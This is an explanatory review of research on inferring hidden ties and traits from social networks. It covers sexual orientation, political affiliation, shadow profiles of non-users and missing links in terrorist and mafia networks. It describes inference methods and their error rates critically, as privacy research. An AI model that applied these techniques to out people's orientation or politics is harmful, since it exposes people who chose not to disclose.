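Platforms use link prediction to suggest friends, and the suggestions can reveal connections that people wanted to keep private. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature had suggested a psychiatrist's patients to one another. According to the New Statesman, the psychiatrist, whom Hill called Lisa, found out when a patient showed her his suggestions and she recognised many of the names.

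Lisa suspected that Facebook had noticed her patients visiting the same place. Facebook replied that it had used location to suggest friends only in a brief, city-level test, according to a passage of Hill's report reproduced in Liberty Blitzkrieg's *Facebook Just Got a Whole Lot Creepier*. Hill thought the more likely cause was Lisa's phone number, which Lisa had given Facebook and her patients probably had in their phones. Hill could not confirm this because medical confidentiality prevented Lisa from putting her in touch with the patients, according to the copy of Hill's report in the AI Incident Database.

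If Hill was right, a single common neighbour caused the suggestions. Most of the patients had probably never met, so the suggestions were poor predictions of friendship. They were still a serious leak, because users could see them and anyone who recognised a few of the names could guess what the others had in common.

Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* (2017) describes a woman, "Leila", who kept her sex work off Facebook and used a different name, email address and phone number for it. Facebook's suggestions still connected her ordinary profile with her clients. Many clients take similar precautions, using separate email addresses and sometimes separate phones. Facebook would not disclose how it linked people, so Leila could not find out what had exposed her or prevent it happening again.

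Weaver (2016) pointed out in *Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps* that someone could also deliberately use the suggestions to identify a person's contacts. Both of Hill's cases are individual accounts with no confirmed cause. They show that people experienced this harm, but only Facebook had the data to determine how common it was.

### Which ties are easy to recover?

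A tie is easiest to recover when it has had time to affect the rest of the network. Dispersion identified spouses more accurately than it identified other partners, and its accuracy was higher for couples who had announced their relationship longer ago. For unmarried couples in their first year, the profile a user viewed most was a better guide than dispersion, but usually only the platform has viewing data. The platform may therefore be able to detect a new relationship long before an outsider could infer it from a friend list.

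It is harder to infer what kind of tie two people have than whether they have one. When dispersion didn't rank a married user's spouse first, the top-ranked friend was often a relative. The top-ranked friend was the spouse or a family member 75.8% of the time.

Friends who seldom meet or call leave little data for any of these methods. Lazer made this point about his own phone study, saying that friendship exists in people's heads and that people can stay friends for years without seeing each other. An affair would also be hard to find with dispersion, because a secret partner usually meets none of the user's family, colleagues and old friends. Backstrom and Kleinberg could not test such cases, because everyone in their main sample had named their partner on Facebook.

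## Can a list of friends give away sexual orientation?

A friend list can sometimes reveal that a man is gay, but researchers have had much less success identifying lesbians and bisexual people. There is also less evidence than the fame of a few studies suggests. A 2018 systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 33 articles that inferred political orientation from digital traces and only seven that inferred sexual orientation. Three of the seven relied on data from other people.

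### The MIT study

In 2007 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), investigated whether a man's Facebook friends could reveal that he was gay. It was their term project for a class on ethics and law online. Marcus (2009) explains in *‘Too much information’* that they could open profiles closed to outsiders because both belonged to Facebook's MIT network. They analysed 4,080 profiles.

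Johnson (2009), in *Project 'Gaydar'*, describes how the students used each person's gender, friends and answer to the "interested in" question, which they took to show sexual orientation. Among the men who answered, 1,544 were straight by this measure, 21 were bisexual and 33 were gay. The gay men had a larger share of gay friends, about seven times as large on average according to the statistics blog FlowingData. Thelwall, in *Homophily in MySpace*, found the same pattern on MySpace, another early social network, where friends tended to share a sexual orientation but not a gender.

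Jernigan and Mistree turned this difference into predictions with logistic regression, which converts a number into a probability. Their number was the percentage of a user's friends who identified themselves as gay men. If that percentage is x, the model has the form:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The training data determine a and b. With invented values of a = −5 and b = 1, a man with no openly gay male friends would have a 0.7% predicted probability of being gay. The probability would be 1.8% if openly gay men made up 1% of his friends, 50% at 5%, and 88% at 7%. A few friends can therefore change the prediction a lot, even if the man has disclosed nothing himself.

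The students then ran the program on 947 men who had not stated an orientation. They happened to know that 10 of these men were gay, and the program flagged all 10.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Even if the 10 had been a random sample of the gay men in the group, a program that found only 74% of gay men would have found all 10 about one time in twenty. They were not a random sample, because men whose classmates knew they were gay had probably told more people, and may have had more gay friends, than men who had told nobody. Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab made a similar point to ABC News in *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009), saying that success with some gay men does not mean that a program could identify the most discreet.

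The check also measured only recall. A program that flagged all 947 men would also have found all 10. Jernigan and Mistree could not estimate precision because they had no way to learn the orientation of everyone else the program flagged. If the undeclared men resembled the declared ones, about 20 of them were gay, and a false alarm rate of 10% would have added about 93 wrong flags.

The technique worked less well for women and for bisexual men. The program had only 21 bisexual men as examples, and the share of a woman's friends who are gay men may not indicate much about her own orientation. Hal Abelson, who co-taught the class, told ABC News that the students could not meet rigorous scientific standards within it, but he still thought the project showed that "information about me isn't just about me".

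### How exposure grows when other people disclose

In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) used a much larger network and could check their predictions. Their data came from Friendster, a social networking site that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive saved Friendster's public pages before the site discontinued its social features. The researchers took the first 20 million accounts, most of them American. Of these, 3,431,335 had public profiles, with 11,074,009 ties between them, or about 6.5 ties per person.

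Friendster users could state whether they wanted to date or have a relationship with men, women or both. The researchers combined this answer with the user's gender to make six classes, such as gay men and bisexual women. Over half of users expressed no romantic interest. The researchers kept these users in the network but did not try to predict their orientation.

About 30% of ties joined two people in the same class, counting men and women with no stated interest as two further classes. Given the sizes of the eight classes, random ties would do so about 21% of the time. The homophily ratio is only about 1.45, lower than the 1.86 for political views on Facebook in New Orleans, although the researchers saw the 30% as a sign that people commonly form ties along lines of orientation. This ratio is for all the classes combined, so a small class could still be much more tightly connected than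 the rest.

For each user, the researchers counted the friends, friends of friends and people three steps away, and recorded their genders, relationship statuses and orientations. They gave extra weight to friends with whom the user shared more mutual friends. They chose a disclosure rate, such as 30%, and randomly marked each user as disclosing with that probability. They trained a random forest on the users who disclosed and used it to predict the orientation of the rest, whose ties were still visible although their profiles were hidden. They ran this procedure ten times at each disclosure rate.

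They scored the predictions with **Cohen's kappa**, which measures how far a model's agreement with the truth exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 40 of 1,000 users are gay men, and a model flags 40 users, of whom 16 are gay men. It classifies 952 people correctly, so its agreement with the truth is 95.2%. Flagging 40 users at random would give an average agreement of 92.3%, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.38. A model that flagged nobody would have a kappa of 0.

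The **privacy leak factor** is the slope of the line that best fits kappa against the disclosure rate. It estimates how much more predictable people who stay silent become as others disclose. For gay men it was 0.24, so raising the disclosure rate from 10% to 90% would raise kappa by about 0.19. For straight men it was 0.02, so the same increase would raise kappa by less than 0.02.

The leak factor measures how quickly predictions improve as more users disclose, not how accurate they are. Predictions for gay men were poor when only 10% of users disclosed, so they had plenty of room to improve. A low leak factor could mean that a model predicts a group well from the start or that it never predicts the group well.

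The leak factor for lesbians on Friendster was 0.02, the same as for straight men, but the model missed nearly all lesbians. Recall stayed between 2% and 4%, while precision rose as high as 60%. Out of 10,000 users with a stated orientation, about 200 were lesbians. At best, the model would find eight of them and wrongly flag about five other people. This particular model would therefore expose few lesbians, but in that case a woman it did flag was about 30 times as likely to be a lesbian as a random user.

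The results also varied little between the ten runs at a given disclosure rate, especially once about 30% of users disclosed, so it hardly mattered which ones they were. One friend's openness does not expose many people, and a user cannot prevent exposure by persuading one friend to be more careful.

### People who are not on the platform

A platform may also be able to infer the orientation of people who never joined. Sarigol and colleagues call this a full shadow profile, while a partial shadow profile covers a user who withheld something. The idea drew public attention in 2013, when a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* describes how some users then found that Facebook held phone numbers they had never given it. Facebook had taken them from their friends' contact lists.

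That incident involved contact details that friends had supplied, not inferred traits. Sarigol and colleagues tested only whether Friendster could have built shadow profiles of sexual orientation, and gave no evidence that any platform does so.

Friendster numbered its accounts in the order people joined, so the researchers could reconstruct the network at an earlier date. They treated everyone who had joined by then as a member and everyone who joined later as a non-user. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists. They trained a random forest on the members, using only information about the people around them in the network, and then used it to predict the orientation of non-users who appeared in a member's contacts.

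Recall rose as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, while precision changed much less. The leak factor in this test measures how much predictions improve as more people join. The table compares it with the factor in the first test, where more users disclosed their orientation.

| Class | Share of users with a stated orientation | Leak factor as more users disclose | Leak factor for non-users as more people join (90% share contacts) |
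|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lesbians | 2% | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Gay men had by far the highest factor in the first test but the second lowest in the other. The much-quoted 0.24 therefore applies to users who withhold their orientation and does not show that gay men are always the most exposed group. For lesbians outside the platform, the factor was indistinguishable from zero.

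The model's predictions for non-users were modestly accurate. When 60% of people were on the network and 90% of those shared their contacts, it correctly classified 52% of non-users who had at least one friend on the network. If these non-users had the same mix of orientations as the users in the first test, labelling everyone a straight man would have been right 47% of the time. The model identified only 9% of gay male non-users when a tenth of their friends on the platform were gay men, which was common. It did better when that share was between a fifth and a half.

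This is far below the 10 out of 10 at MIT. One likely reason is that the Friendster model had to choose among six classes and would need strong evidence to choose a class with 4% of users over one with 47%. A lower threshold for flagging men as gay would catch more gay men but also flag more straight men.

In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), David Garcia returned to the Friendster archive and predicted the marital status and sexual orientation of people who had not yet joined. Science News reports that gay men on Friendster tended to be friends with other gay men and with women, so both the orientation and the gender of a man's friends were clues. Garcia deliberately used only basic public information and kept the predictions weak so that nobody could use his method to build real profiles. A platform with richer data could presumably make more accurate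 predictions.

The main result in Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, is that predictions about non-users improved with the size of the network, with the share of members who disclosed information, and with the product of the two. The product matters because a friend can expose a non-user only by both joining and sharing. If a non-user has ten friends, 40% of them join, and half of those share their contacts, the non-user appears in two contact lists on average. If 80% join, the average rises to four, and if all of those share their contacts, it rises to eight. Raising either percentage has a larger effect when the other is already high.

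As in the Facebook study by Horvát and colleagues, the "non-users" in both Friendster studies were users who joined later. The researchers also had to guess how many members shared their contacts. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, replaced that guess with evidence from a platform that was still active. They took a random sample of Twitter users and looked only at contacts who had joined earlier and had used Twitter's phone app, which gave Twitter access to their address books. They predicted that each user's location was the most common city among those contacts. The median error was 69 km, compared with 6,309 km for random contacts, and the predicted city was correct 32% of the time.

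That study is good evidence that contacts can reveal facts about people before they join, but it did not test sexual orientation. Friends often live near one another for practical reasons, so location is much easier to infer than sexual orientation.

### Whose decision is it?

Sarigol and colleagues conclude that privacy is collective, because what one person can keep private depends on what others disclose. Their results conflict with the common idea that privacy is an individual choice, in which each person decides what to reveal and accepts the consequences. Garcia compares privacy to climate change, which nobody can solve alone.

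The main question is whose consent counts. After the 2013 leak, according to Sarigol and colleagues, Facebook officials argued that there had been no breach of privacy because members had submitted their contacts' data voluntarily. But the contacts themselves had submitted nothing. The members who shared the data had done nothing wrong, Garcia told Science News, since people give friends their phone numbers to use. Likewise, a gay man has every right to be open about his orientation, even if this has the side effect of exposing a friend who is not.

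Some researchers thought that the MIT project had been overinterpreted. Jason Kaufman, then at Harvard, told ABC News that people commonly judge others by their acquaintances and that the students had only added software and data. Donath said that picking up clues about one another is part of what makes the world social. People have long drawn such inferences about people they know, but a program can draw them about millions of strangers at once without their noticing.

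### Likes as a network of people and pages

A person's interests can reveal sexual orientation without any information about their friends. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had let an app collect their Facebook Likes. A Like connects a person to a page, such as a band, a shop or a television programme, so the data form a network of people and pages in which two strangers who like the same page are two steps apart.

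The researchers wrote this network as a table with one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 Likes. Each cell held a 1 if the person had liked that item and a 0 if not, and over 99% of the cells were 0. They compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a method that finds sets of pages that the same people tend to like, so that a few dozen numbers could represent each person's row. They used 30 numbers per person to predict sexual orientation with a logistic regression, which they tested on people who were not in the training data.

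Users were labelled as gay if their profile expressed interest only in people of the same sex, which applied to 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women. The AUC was 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.75 for lesbians from straight women.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on popular pages that were weak clues. Liking Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*, for example, was moderately indicative of being gay. Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If 4.3% of men are gay and a man has five independent Likes that each double the odds, the probability that he is gay rises to about 59%. The true figure would be lower because real Likes overlap, as when fans of one musical also like another. But a man who avoids every explicitly gay page might still be identifiable from his other Likes.

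Even here, the prediction depends on other people's disclosures. The model can interpret a man's own Likes only because other men with similar Likes had stated their orientation. Kosinski and colleagues hoped that companies would protect users by giving them transparency and control over their information. In a set of slides, Garcia quotes that passage and asks whether anyone can guarantee individual control.

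### Why 88% does not mean that 88% of flags are right

The University of Cambridge announced that the models were "88% accurate for determining male sexuality". The figure is an AUC of 0.88, which means that the model scores a randomly chosen gay man higher than a randomly chosen straight man about 88% of the time. It doesn't mean that 88% of the men the model calls gay are gay. That share also depends on the makeup of the sample, which has about 22 straight men for every gay man.

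The AUC alone does not determine precision, so estimating precision requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of gay and straight users follow two bell curves of equal width, the published AUCs and base rates imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 people.

| Group and threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
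| Men, balanced | 80% | 20% | 34 | 194 | 15% |
| Men, strict | 35% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| Men, very strict | 18% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Women, balanced | 68% | 32% | 16 | 309 | 5% |

At the balanced threshold, about 85% of the men flagged as gay would be straight. A stricter threshold makes the flags more reliable but misses most gay men. The same trade-off appeared on Friendster, where the few women the model identified as lesbians often were, but it missed almost all the other lesbians.

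Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) make the same objection in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* to studies that tried to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If 4% of people are gay, even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly for half of the people it flagged to be gay.

The predictions can do harm even when their precision is low. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's well-being, freedom or life. A family or an official who wants to punish gay people may act on a 15% chance, and a straight man whom a program flags as gay has no easy way to prove it wrong.

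### What the labels measure

All these studies checked their predictions against what users had said about themselves, apart from the 10 men at MIT. This leaves out people who conceal their orientation, for whom the inference matters most. They may have fewer openly gay friends or avoid adding them online, and a model would then identify them less often than the published results suggest. They could also be easier to identify in some settings, for instance if their friends are open about their orientation. Studies that hide a declared orientation and then predict it cannot show which is more common.

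The declared answers are also questionable. About 15% of the Friendster men who had stated an interest counted as bisexual, compared with 1.3% of those at MIT. A difference that large probably reflects how people used the two sites more than their orientation. For example, a user who ticked every box to seem open to meeting people would have been labeled bisexual. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels, and some of its successes may come from predicting how people fill in forms.

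Gelman and colleagues object to the categories. Researchers have long distinguished between identity, desire and behaviour, which often do not match. For example, a man may have sex with men without calling himself gay, or call himself gay without having had a relationship. They consider dividing people into gay and straight especially misleading for women, among whom bisexuality may be the most common form of same-sex attraction. Kosinski and colleagues used only two labels, neither of which was for bisexual people. Sarigol and colleagues included bisexual people, but used the simplest classification their data allowed and treated gender as birth sex, which leaves out many transgender and non-binary people.

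Nearly all the evidence also comes from the United States. The 2018 review lists one study that used check-ins on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform, but the studies based on friends covered one American university and a network of mostly American users. In a country where being openly gay is dangerous, few people would declare it, so a model would have little local data to learn from. On Friendster, predictions for lesbians and bisexual men were no more precise than guessing until more than 30% of users disclosed. Someone could still apply a model trained elsewhere, but its error rate there would be unknown, and errors there could do the most harm.

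Friendster closed in 2015, and Facebook removed the "interested in" field from profiles on 1 December 2022, according to Fox Business' *Facebook to remove religious and political views, 'interested in' information from profiles* (2022). Outsiders can therefore no longer collect the labels that the MIT students used. Facebook still has the friendship ties and may be able to infer orientation from what people post and click, but nobody outside the company can measure how well.

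There is little recent evidence on whether a person's friend list reveals their sexual orientation. The best-known results still come from student profiles collected in 2007, Facebook Likes from before the platform's later changes, and the archive of a site that no longer exists.

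## Can connections give away political affiliation?

Connections can reveal the political affiliation of people who engage with politics online, but there is much less evidence about everyone else. Political predictions are easier to check than predictions of sexual orientation, because researchers can compare them with American records of party registration and campaign donations instead of relying on profiles.

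Much of the research uses Twitter (now X), where users follow accounts and can retweet messages to their own followers. People tend to retweet messages they agree with, so retweets separate political camps sharply. *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (Barberá, 2015) quotes a 2011 study by Conover and colleagues, which found "extremely limited connectivity between left- and right-leaning users" in the American network of political retweets. When a network splits like this, knowing the politics of a few people in each cluster is enough to guess the rest. Conover and colleagues reached 95% accuracy, which was the best result in the field according to *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013).

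Other kinds of ties separate the camps less well. Barberá cites two studies that found frequent exchanges across the political divide on Twitter. Homophily among Facebook friends in New Orleans was also much weaker for political views than for high school.

### Placing users by the politicians they follow

Barberá's model places users and political accounts on the same left-right line, without needing any user to state a view. It assumes that people prefer to follow accounts close to their own position. The probability that user i follows account j is:

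P(i follows j) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

Here θᵢ is the user's position and φⱼ is the account's position. The probability falls as the squared distance between them grows, and γ sets how steeply it falls. αⱼ is the account's popularity and βᵢ is the user's interest in politics. The function logit⁻¹ turns the total into a probability, as in the MIT students' model.

Popularity matters because almost everyone interested in politics may follow a president. Suppose a conservative account is at +1, a conservative user at +0.8 and a liberal user at −0.8. With invented values of γ = 1 and β = −1, the model gives:

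| Conservative account | Chance that the conservative user follows it | Chance that the liberal user follows it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little known (α = 0) | 26% | 1.4% | 18 |
| Famous (α = 3) | 88% | 22% | 3.9 |

Following the little-known account is much stronger evidence of being conservative than following the famous one, just as a shared friend with few ties is stronger evidence of a friendship. Not following the famous account is evidence of being liberal, since the liberal user is about six times as likely as the conservative not to follow it.

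In practice all the positions are unknown, and the algorithm estimates them together from who follows whom. Barberá chose 318 American accounts belonging to politicians, think tanks, news outlets and similar sources. He first placed these accounts using 10,000 users who followed at least ten of them, then placed the other users one at a time. He left out non-political accounts because people also cluster by other traits, so the main dimension in the whole network might not be politics.

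The estimates for members of Congress correlated strongly with their voting records, at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. The correlation was only 0.55 among Republicans and 0.61 among Democrats, so the model was better at telling the parties apart than at ranking members within each party.

Barberá also matched 2,707 users to records of campaign donations. Of those the model placed to the left of the median voter, 98% had given to Democrats, and of those it placed to the right, 90% had given to Republicans. The model was right for about 95% of donors overall, whereas guessing "Democrat" for everyone would have been right for about 64%.

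The method has also worked outside the United States, though less evenly. Briatte and Gallic (2015) used it to estimate the political positions of over 1,000 French politicians and got results consistent with existing measures. In Barberá's British data, the Liberal Democrats almost overlapped with the Conservatives, perhaps because the two parties were in coalition. Placing people on a single line works better in the United States, where economic and social views tend to go together, than in countries where they often diverge.

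These results apply to an unusually political group of users. About 32.9 million accounts followed at least one of the 318 American accounts, but Barberá kept only 301,537 of them, less than 1%. He removed inactive accounts and people outside the United States, and required each remaining user to follow at least three political accounts and to have tweeted at least three times about Obama or Romney before the 2012 election. This suited his main aim of measuring politicians' positions, because well-informed followers are useful for that. The model could infer hardly anything about someone who follows no politicians, except a lack of interest.

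Following a politician is also the user's own choice, like a Facebook Like. A user who follows several senators from one party has already disclosed a good deal, even without naming the party, whereas a friend list can expose someone through what other people disclose.

### What happens with ordinary users

Cohen and Ruths suspected that published accuracies were high because researchers had tested their methods on people whose politics were obvious. They collected three groups of American Twitter users, including one of governors and members of Congress and another of people whose profiles stated a political allegiance.

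The third group was meant to represent ordinary users who sometimes discuss politics. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users who did not mention a party in their profiles. They looked for tweets with political hashtags that both parties used about equally, because hashtags that one party favoured would have filled the group with easy cases. Five paid workers read up to ten of each user's tweets, and a user stayed in the group only if at least three workers agreed on a party. About 3% of the 10,000 remained.

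They trained and tested a standard classifier separately on each group:

| Group | Users | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Users who declared their politics | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who discussed politics | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The classifier beat the simplest guess by 40 points for politicians but by only 8 points for ordinary users. Even the 68% is probably too high for the general public, because it leaves out people who never discussed politics and those whose tweets the workers could not classify.

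The test population matters so much because the people whose politics researchers can easily label are also the easiest to classify. Politicians talk about politics constantly and use their party's vocabulary. The hashtag #obamacare was the fifth most common among the politicians and the 4,113th among the ordinary users. The topics that Republicans and Democrats discussed overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among ordinary users, so topics were less useful for classifying ordinary users.

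A classifier trained on people whose political affiliation is easy to infer can still do poorly on others. When Cohen and Ruths trained a classifier on one group and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 54% and 72%. An accuracy of 91% on politicians is therefore weak evidence of how well the same classifier would do on their constituents.

Cohen and Ruths's classifier relied mainly on words and hashtags. It used how many accounts a person was connected to, but not which ones, so the fall to 68% does not measure how well a follower network would do. They suggested that whom people follow, and how their neighbours behave, might help classify ordinary users. But network studies have the same selection problem, as Barberá's sample shows.

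The problem persisted in research on text. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues reported in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017) that automatic prediction from posts had succeeded only at separating publicly declared liberals from declared conservatives in the United States. They instead used a seven-point ideology scale that includes moderates. Moderates also tend to post less about politics. Users near the centre made up almost 40% of Barberá's sample but sent only 21% of the tweets about the two presidential candidates.

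Accuracy is a reasonable measure here because the two big American parties are similar in size. It would be misleading for a small activist movement. Because so few people belong to the movement, a government using an equally accurate model to look for members would mostly flag non-members.

### When friends differ but friends of friends are alike

Having friends from both parties does not necessarily keep a person's politics private, for the same reason that friends of friends revealed gender in the college networks. Some people strongly prefer friends of one kind, whatever kind they are themselves, a pattern Altenburger and Ugander call **monophily**.

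Suppose half a town votes Red and half votes Blue. Half the people have friends who are 80% Red, and the other half have friends who are 80% Blue, regardless of how they vote themselves. A Red voter is then as likely to have mostly Blue friends as mostly Red ones, so guessing that people vote the way most of their friends do is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

Each of a Red voter's friends has an 80% chance of being someone whose friends are mostly Red. A stranger who can see the friend lists of five of the voter's friends can guess the party with a majority on most of those lists. This guess is right 94% of the time, and it doesn't depend on the five friends' own politics.

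Altenburger and Ugander ran a similar test on simulated networks with monophily and no homophily. Methods based on friends had no predictive power, while methods based on friends of friends worked well.

The index of monophily, φ, is 0 if everyone in a group has the same tendency to choose friends from that group and 1 if each person's friends are all of one kind. If h is the average share of friends from a person's own group, the variance of that share between people, beyond what chance would produce, is φh(1 − h). For gender at Amherst College, φ was 0.04 and h was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, so students' preferences typically differed from the average by about ten percentage points. One friend with a preference that mild is a weak clue, but students in the college networks had more than 70 friends on average, which gives many such clues to combine.

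Friendship lists can reveal personal traits even when the number of friends each person can name is limited. In a survey of American schools, each student could name at most five male and five female friends, which kept the lists fairly balanced by gender. Knowing which students had named a person as a friend still helped to predict that person's gender.

In *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends*, Altenburger and Ugander (2018) studied links between 1,222 political blogs. They report that about 90% of the links of both liberal and conservative blogs were to blogs on the same side. Monophily was also much higher than for gender at Amherst, with φ at 0.23 for liberal blogs and 0.19 for conservative ones. Ugander told Scientific American (*Friends of Friends Can Reveal Hidden Information about a Person*) that a few blogs were "crossovers", such as liberal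 blogs that tended to link to conservative ones.

Homophily among the blogs is so strong that the majority affiliation of a blog's neighbours would usually predict its own, even without using monophily. Monophily could matter more in ordinary friendship networks, where relatives and colleagues often disagree about politics, but this cannot be tested with the blog data. Political bloggers are also the kind of vocal users whom Cohen and Ruths found easiest to classify.

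### Combining friends with behaviour

Someone whose friends reveal little about them may still be exposed by their own behavior. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, tested this with 1.1 million users of Google+, Google's social network at the time. They combined 5.3 million friendships with 3.6 million public reviews of apps, films, books and other items on Google Play.

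Their model spreads a fixed number of votes outwards from the person whose attribute it is guessing. In each round, everyone holding votes passes them to friends, to people who reviewed the same items and to people with the same listed attributes. A tenth of the votes return to the starting person, which keeps the votes concentrated on similar people. Finally, each person divides their votes among the attributes on their own profile, such as the cities they have lived in, and the model guesses the attribute with the most votes.

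Gong and Liu predicted people's majors, employers and cities. They thought that the method would also work for political views but did not test it. Averaged over the three attributes, their reported gains imply that the first guess was right about this often:

| Information used | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| Only how common each answer is | 7% |
| Reviews | 21% |
| Friends (best existing method) | 36% |
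| Friends and reviews | 43% |

Adding review data to friendship data helped only with the right model. A standard classifier given both scored under 30%, worse than using friendship data alone.

The model's confidence also indicated which of its guesses were more reliable. It named the correct city for 57% of the people tested, but for 92% of the half it was most confident about, which means it was right for only about 22% of the other half. Average accuracy can therefore hide a large group of people whose information can be inferred much more reliably, and an advertiser or a police force could choose to act only on the guesses about them.

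This test also favoured active users. Everyone in it had reviewed at least five items, although only a third of the users in the data had reviewed any. The model was more accurate for people with more reviews.

### Networks and text in newer models

Newer political models often combine ties with text. *Retweet-bert* (Jiang, Ren and Ferrara, 2022) uses the retweet network and the wording of users' profile descriptions. It scored 96–97% on two Twitter datasets, one about COVID-19 and the other about the 2020 American election. The score is a macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each political side and then averages the results. It does not show how much the ties contributed, and it does not cover people who never retweet, because they are not in the retweet network.

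Language models can now infer political alignment without network data. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two large language models could reliably identify people's political alignment even from discussions that were not explicitly political. In 2013, Cohen and Ruths thought it would be very hard, if not impossible, to infer the politics of someone who never mentions politics. The new result is strong evidence that avoiding political topics no longer gives much protection to people who write a lot online.

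This evidence is about text, though, and does not show that a friend list alone has become more revealing. Text and ties are related because people pick up tastes and habits of speech from those around them, which is one reason ordinary conversation can be a clue to politics. A GNN can combine the two, but researchers would still need to test them separately to find out what the ties contribute, as Gong and Liu did with friends and reviews.

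## Can the members of a covert group be found from a partial record?

Models can often recover missing ties among people whom investigators already suspect of belonging to a covert group. There is much less evidence that models can find members whom nobody suspects.

Finding missing ties between known members of a covert group and finding unknown members in a larger population both start from an incomplete network, but their base rates are very different. A standard dataset on the Hamburg cell, an al-Qaeda group linked to the attacks of 11 September 2001, has 12 people and 23 ties. Twelve people form 66 pairs, so a random pair has a 35% chance of having a tie. If a city of a million people has 50 members of a covert group, a random resident has a 0.005% chance of being one. A model with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 45 of the members and about 10,000 other people.

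The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme tried to search a whole population by scoring mobile phone users in Pakistan. In most published studies, researchers instead hide some of the ties in a small, known group and try to recover them.

### Filling gaps in a known group

In *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, Moses Boudourides studied six networks of 9 to 50 people, five from terrorist plots and one from a London gang. Boudourides hid a random 30% of the interactions in each network and tested how well different methods distinguished the hidden interactions from random pairs or groups with no recorded interaction. The table shows the AUC, averaged over ten trials, for ties between two people (using Adamic-Adar) and for interactions of any size.

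| Network | People | Triangles per tie | Ties: Adamic-Adar | Any size: average Adamic-Adar | Any size: CHESHIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali bombing, 2005 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Australian embassy bombing, 2004 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Hamburg cell, 2001 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Christmas Eve bombings, 2000 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Bali bombing, 2002 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
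| London gang, 2005–2009 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Adamic-Adar did best in networks with many triangles, which are groups of three people who all have ties to one another, because triangles give a hidden pair shared contacts. It barely beat guessing on the Christmas Eve network, which had 16 ties and only five triangles. A group that keeps its cells apart therefore leaves a model fewer shared contacts to use in predicting hidden ties.

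An AUC of 0.89 is useful in a group as small as the Hamburg cell. If the scores of ties and non-ties follow two bell curves of equal width, a balanced threshold would find about 80% of the hidden ties, and about 40% of the pairs it flagged would be real ties. For the London gang, about 4% of the flagged pairs would be real ties. The gang's 50 members form 1,225 pairs, and hiding 30% of their 85 ties leaves only about 26 to find.

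The last column is for CHESHIRE, a neural network that scores a whole set of people at once. It starts with a list of numbers for each person, based on the recorded groups that include them. For each candidate group, it updates each member's list using the other members' lists, combines the results into one list for the group and turns that into a score. CHESHIRE did better than averaging the Adamic-Adar scores of all the pairs in the group on all six networks, by 0.04 to 0.14, and by much more on a network built from Jeffrey Epstein's emails (0.91 against 0.57).

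CHESHIRE was therefore most useful for inferring which people acted together, while the simple scores still did well on ties between two people. But the data do not record who met as a group. Boudourides counted any set of people who all had ties to one another as a group, so three people who met only in pairs would also count.

In *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016) looked for ties that the police had actually missed. They used Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation of drug trafficking by the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Police wiretaps gave a network of 182 people with 247 ties, which left 16,224 pairs with no recorded call. As the case moved towards trial, the police had mostly discarded ties between people with few shared contacts. The researchers reasoned that pairs with many shared contacts but no recorded call might have real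 ties that the police had overlooked. Seventeen pairs had at least three shared contacts.

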